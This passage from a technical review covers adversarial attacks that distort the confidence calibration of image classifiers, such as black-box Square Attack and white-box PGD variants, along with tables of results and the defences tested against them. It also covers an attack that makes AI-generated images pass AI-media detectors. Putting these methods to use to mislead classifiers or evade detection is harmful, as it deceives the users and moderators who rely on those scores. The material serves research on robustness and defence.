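ACE attacks the ranking of answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, instead measured how far an attacker can raise the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They tested four attacks, all of which keep the predicted label:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the difference between the two highest probabilities.
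- The overconfidence attack pushes the highest probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does.
- The random confidence attack picks a random target for each image and moves the confidence up or down to reach it.

The black-box form adapts Square Attack, a random search also used in AutoAttack. It keeps a change only if it improves the objective without altering the label, and it runs for up to 1,000 iterations. The white-box form uses ten steps of PGD. Full steps would often change the label, so this form randomly discards most of each step when lowering confidence and a fifth of it when raising confidence. Both forms use an l-infinity budget of 0.05, well above the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

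The next table gives the calibration error on CIFAR-100 for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT.

| Attack | ResNet-50, black-box | ResNet-50, white-box | ViT, black-box | ViT, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.213 | 0.572 | 0.277 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.187 | 0.616 | 0.260 |
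| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.187 | 0.549 | 0.236 |

On images of German traffic signs, the black-box maximum attack raised the error from 0.019 to 0.419 for ResNet-50 and from 0.040 to 0.519 for ViT. On CIFAR-100, it raised the error of a Swin transformer from 0.026 to 0.461. Neither architecture nor network size offered much protection.

The overconfidence attack improved ViT's calibration. The network had been underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.935 and an average confidence of 0.882, so raising its confidence brought the two closer together. This attack can do little to increase the calibration error of an accurate network, because there are few wrong answers to be overconfident about. It may still seriously harm a user who relies on a confidence threshold to catch those wrong answers.

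Raising confidence also takes more queries to the network than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it to about 99% took 36.5. The softmax function explains at least part of the difference. With two classes, the logit gap has to shrink by 0.81 for confidence to fall from 90% to 80%, but it has to grow by 2.40 for confidence to rise from 90% to 99%.

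The white-box attack did less damage on CIFAR-100 than the black-box attack, even though it has more information. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the steps it discards to keep the label. The white-box "maximum" attack even produced a lower calibration error than the plain underconfidence attack. Both results are signs of a weak attack, so the white-box figures are a poor measure of how much an attacker with full access could achieve.

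The theoretical maximum is much higher than any of these figures. Suppose the accuracy is $q$ and there are $K$ classes. Wrong answers given with full confidence each contribute a gap of 1, and right answers given with the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$, each contribute a gap of $1-1/K$. The calibration error is then

$$q\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1-q) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 this is 0.99, but the measured value was 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of iterations, but their stopping rule probably contributes too. The attack stops lowering confidence once the two highest probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, which often happens near 0.5. If every right answer ended at a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the error would be 0.56, close to the measured value.

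Detectors built for ordinary attacks often missed these. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on unusual frequencies in the network's internal features had an AUROC of 100% against the original Square Attack, 71% against the underconfidence version and 52% against the overconfidence version. But its AUROC stayed at about 95% or higher against the white-box attacks on traffic signs.

### Which defences helped

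Obadinma and colleagues then ran the black-box maximum attack against a range of defences. The table gives the calibration error of ResNet-50 before and after the attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, before | After | Traffic signs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.019 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.019 | 0.396 |
| Splines | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.018 | 0.129 |
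| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| Misleading output scores (AAA) | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.019 | 0.097 |

Recalibration methods fitted to ordinary images did not reliably protect against these attacks. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, so it cannot raise confidence in right answers while lowering it in wrong ones. Splines, which fit a flexible curve that maps confidence to actual accuracy, helped on traffic signs but not on CIFAR-100.

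Training on calibration attacks did worse than ordinary adversarial training. A likely reason is that its training images came from the white-box attack, the weaker of the two.

AAA slightly alters the network's output scores so that a query-based attack searches in the wrong direction. This makes the attack fail without removing the vulnerability, much as gradient masking does. An attacker with full access could probably ignore the altered scores and use the original logits.

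Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, had the lowest calibration error after the attack in five of their six combinations of network and dataset. It maps all confidences into a narrow range near the top of the scale, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. In a simplified version, every confidence $c$ in the ten-image example could become $0.8 + 0.2c$. After the attack, the system would answer for nine images instead of three, and its error rate would fall from 67% to 22%. But the two wrong answers would still rank first and third in confidence. The method makes the average confidence plausible again but largely preserves the attacker's ranking, so it does little to help a user separate right answers from wrong ones.

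### Does adversarial training make confidence more trustworthy?

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that robust networks were generally less overconfident than ordinary ones. Users could reject many of the robust networks' errors because their confidence was low, even on adversarial examples as well as on clean images. Changing the activation function or the way a network shrinks its internal feature maps could also raise confidence in right answers while leaving it low for wrong ones. According to the study, however, robust networks seem to overfit to the attacks used in training, so the advantage may not carry over to other attacks.

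Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are markedly underconfident, so a system with a high confidence threshold may reject many of their right answers. Obadinma and colleagues tested three robust CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench and found calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.19 before any attack, about three times that of their ordinary ResNet-50. The maximum attack raised the errors only to between 0.21 and 0.25. Obadinma and colleagues consider these networks unsuitable where calibration matters, because the errors are high even without an attack.

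Recalibration can correct the underconfidence on ordinary images, but it does not give the system new information. In a two-class network, multiplying all logits by about 3.5 turns a confidence of 65% into 90%. A threshold of 90% then accepts exactly the images that a threshold of 65% accepted before. Rejection depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and on whether that ranking holds under attack.

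Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training protects against these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues found that adversarial training with fewer attack steps than the RobustBench networks typically use reduced the damage from the maximum attack in all six combinations they tested. It also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples and concluded that it was not significantly more robust to ACE. Their figures do show a benefit at the white-box budget of 0.0005, where its average error rate was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary network. At 0.005 the benefit was gone, and the rates were 57.0% and 55.3%.

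Confidence-calibrated adversarial training may make it easier for an attacker to get correct answers rejected. It trains the classifier's confidence to fall steeply around each photograph, so a tiny change to the image may be enough.

Researchers have more recently studied where a robust network's confidence comes from. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, studied inverse adversarial examples, which are images changed to raise the probability of the correct class. Some training methods use them as a reference for what a confident answer should look like. For a correctly classified image, an inverse adversarial example is the same as the result of an overconfidence attack.

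Luo and colleagues used heat maps to show which image regions most influenced a network's answer. As the inverse attack became stronger, these regions moved from the object to the background, especially in a network trained on inverse examples. Confidence could therefore rise without more evidence of the object. Backgrounds can also help classification. When Luo and colleagues removed them from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell for many classes but hardly changed or rose for others. Their training method estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads, and corrects the logits accordingly.

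Obadinma and colleagues saw almost no change in similar heat maps after overconfidence attacks. This need not conflict with the finding by Luo and colleagues, who measured the overlap with the background on adversarially trained networks, whereas Obadinma and colleagues looked at a few representative images on an ordinarily trained network.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested classifiers that estimate the probability that a picture is AI-generated. Their attack changes labels, because it aims to pass off generated images as real, but they also measured how it affected the detectors' confidence.

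The experiment compared 1,000 images, generated with Stable Diffusion from ten prompts, with real photographs. The attack changed pixel intensities by up to 16/255 in a strip at the top or bottom of the image, where a meme would have its caption. The strip covered 22% of the image's height. The attack used PGD and averaged over random resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortions so that the changes would survive on social media.

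Calibration error rose from 0.167 on unaltered images to 0.251 with a strip at the bottom and 0.237 with one at the top. This increase of about a half was far smaller than the calibration attacks achieved, but the direction of the error also changed. The main detector was 97% accurate on unaltered images, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of the 0.167 error, and the rest must have been underconfidence. Budhkar and colleagues found that under attack the detectors became overconfident about generated images they labelled as real, so a moderator who had learned that the detector's scores were too cautious would be badly misled.

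The attack's success rate is less clear. In one table, 78% of the generated images passed as real and overall accuracy was 88.5%. If half the test images were generated, as the balanced dataset suggests, accuracy could not have been above 61%. Another table gives a success rate of 35.6% and an accuracy of 82.0%, which are consistent with each other. These figures are close to those for a weaker version of the attack that adds the same pattern to every image, so the two sets of results may have been mixed up.
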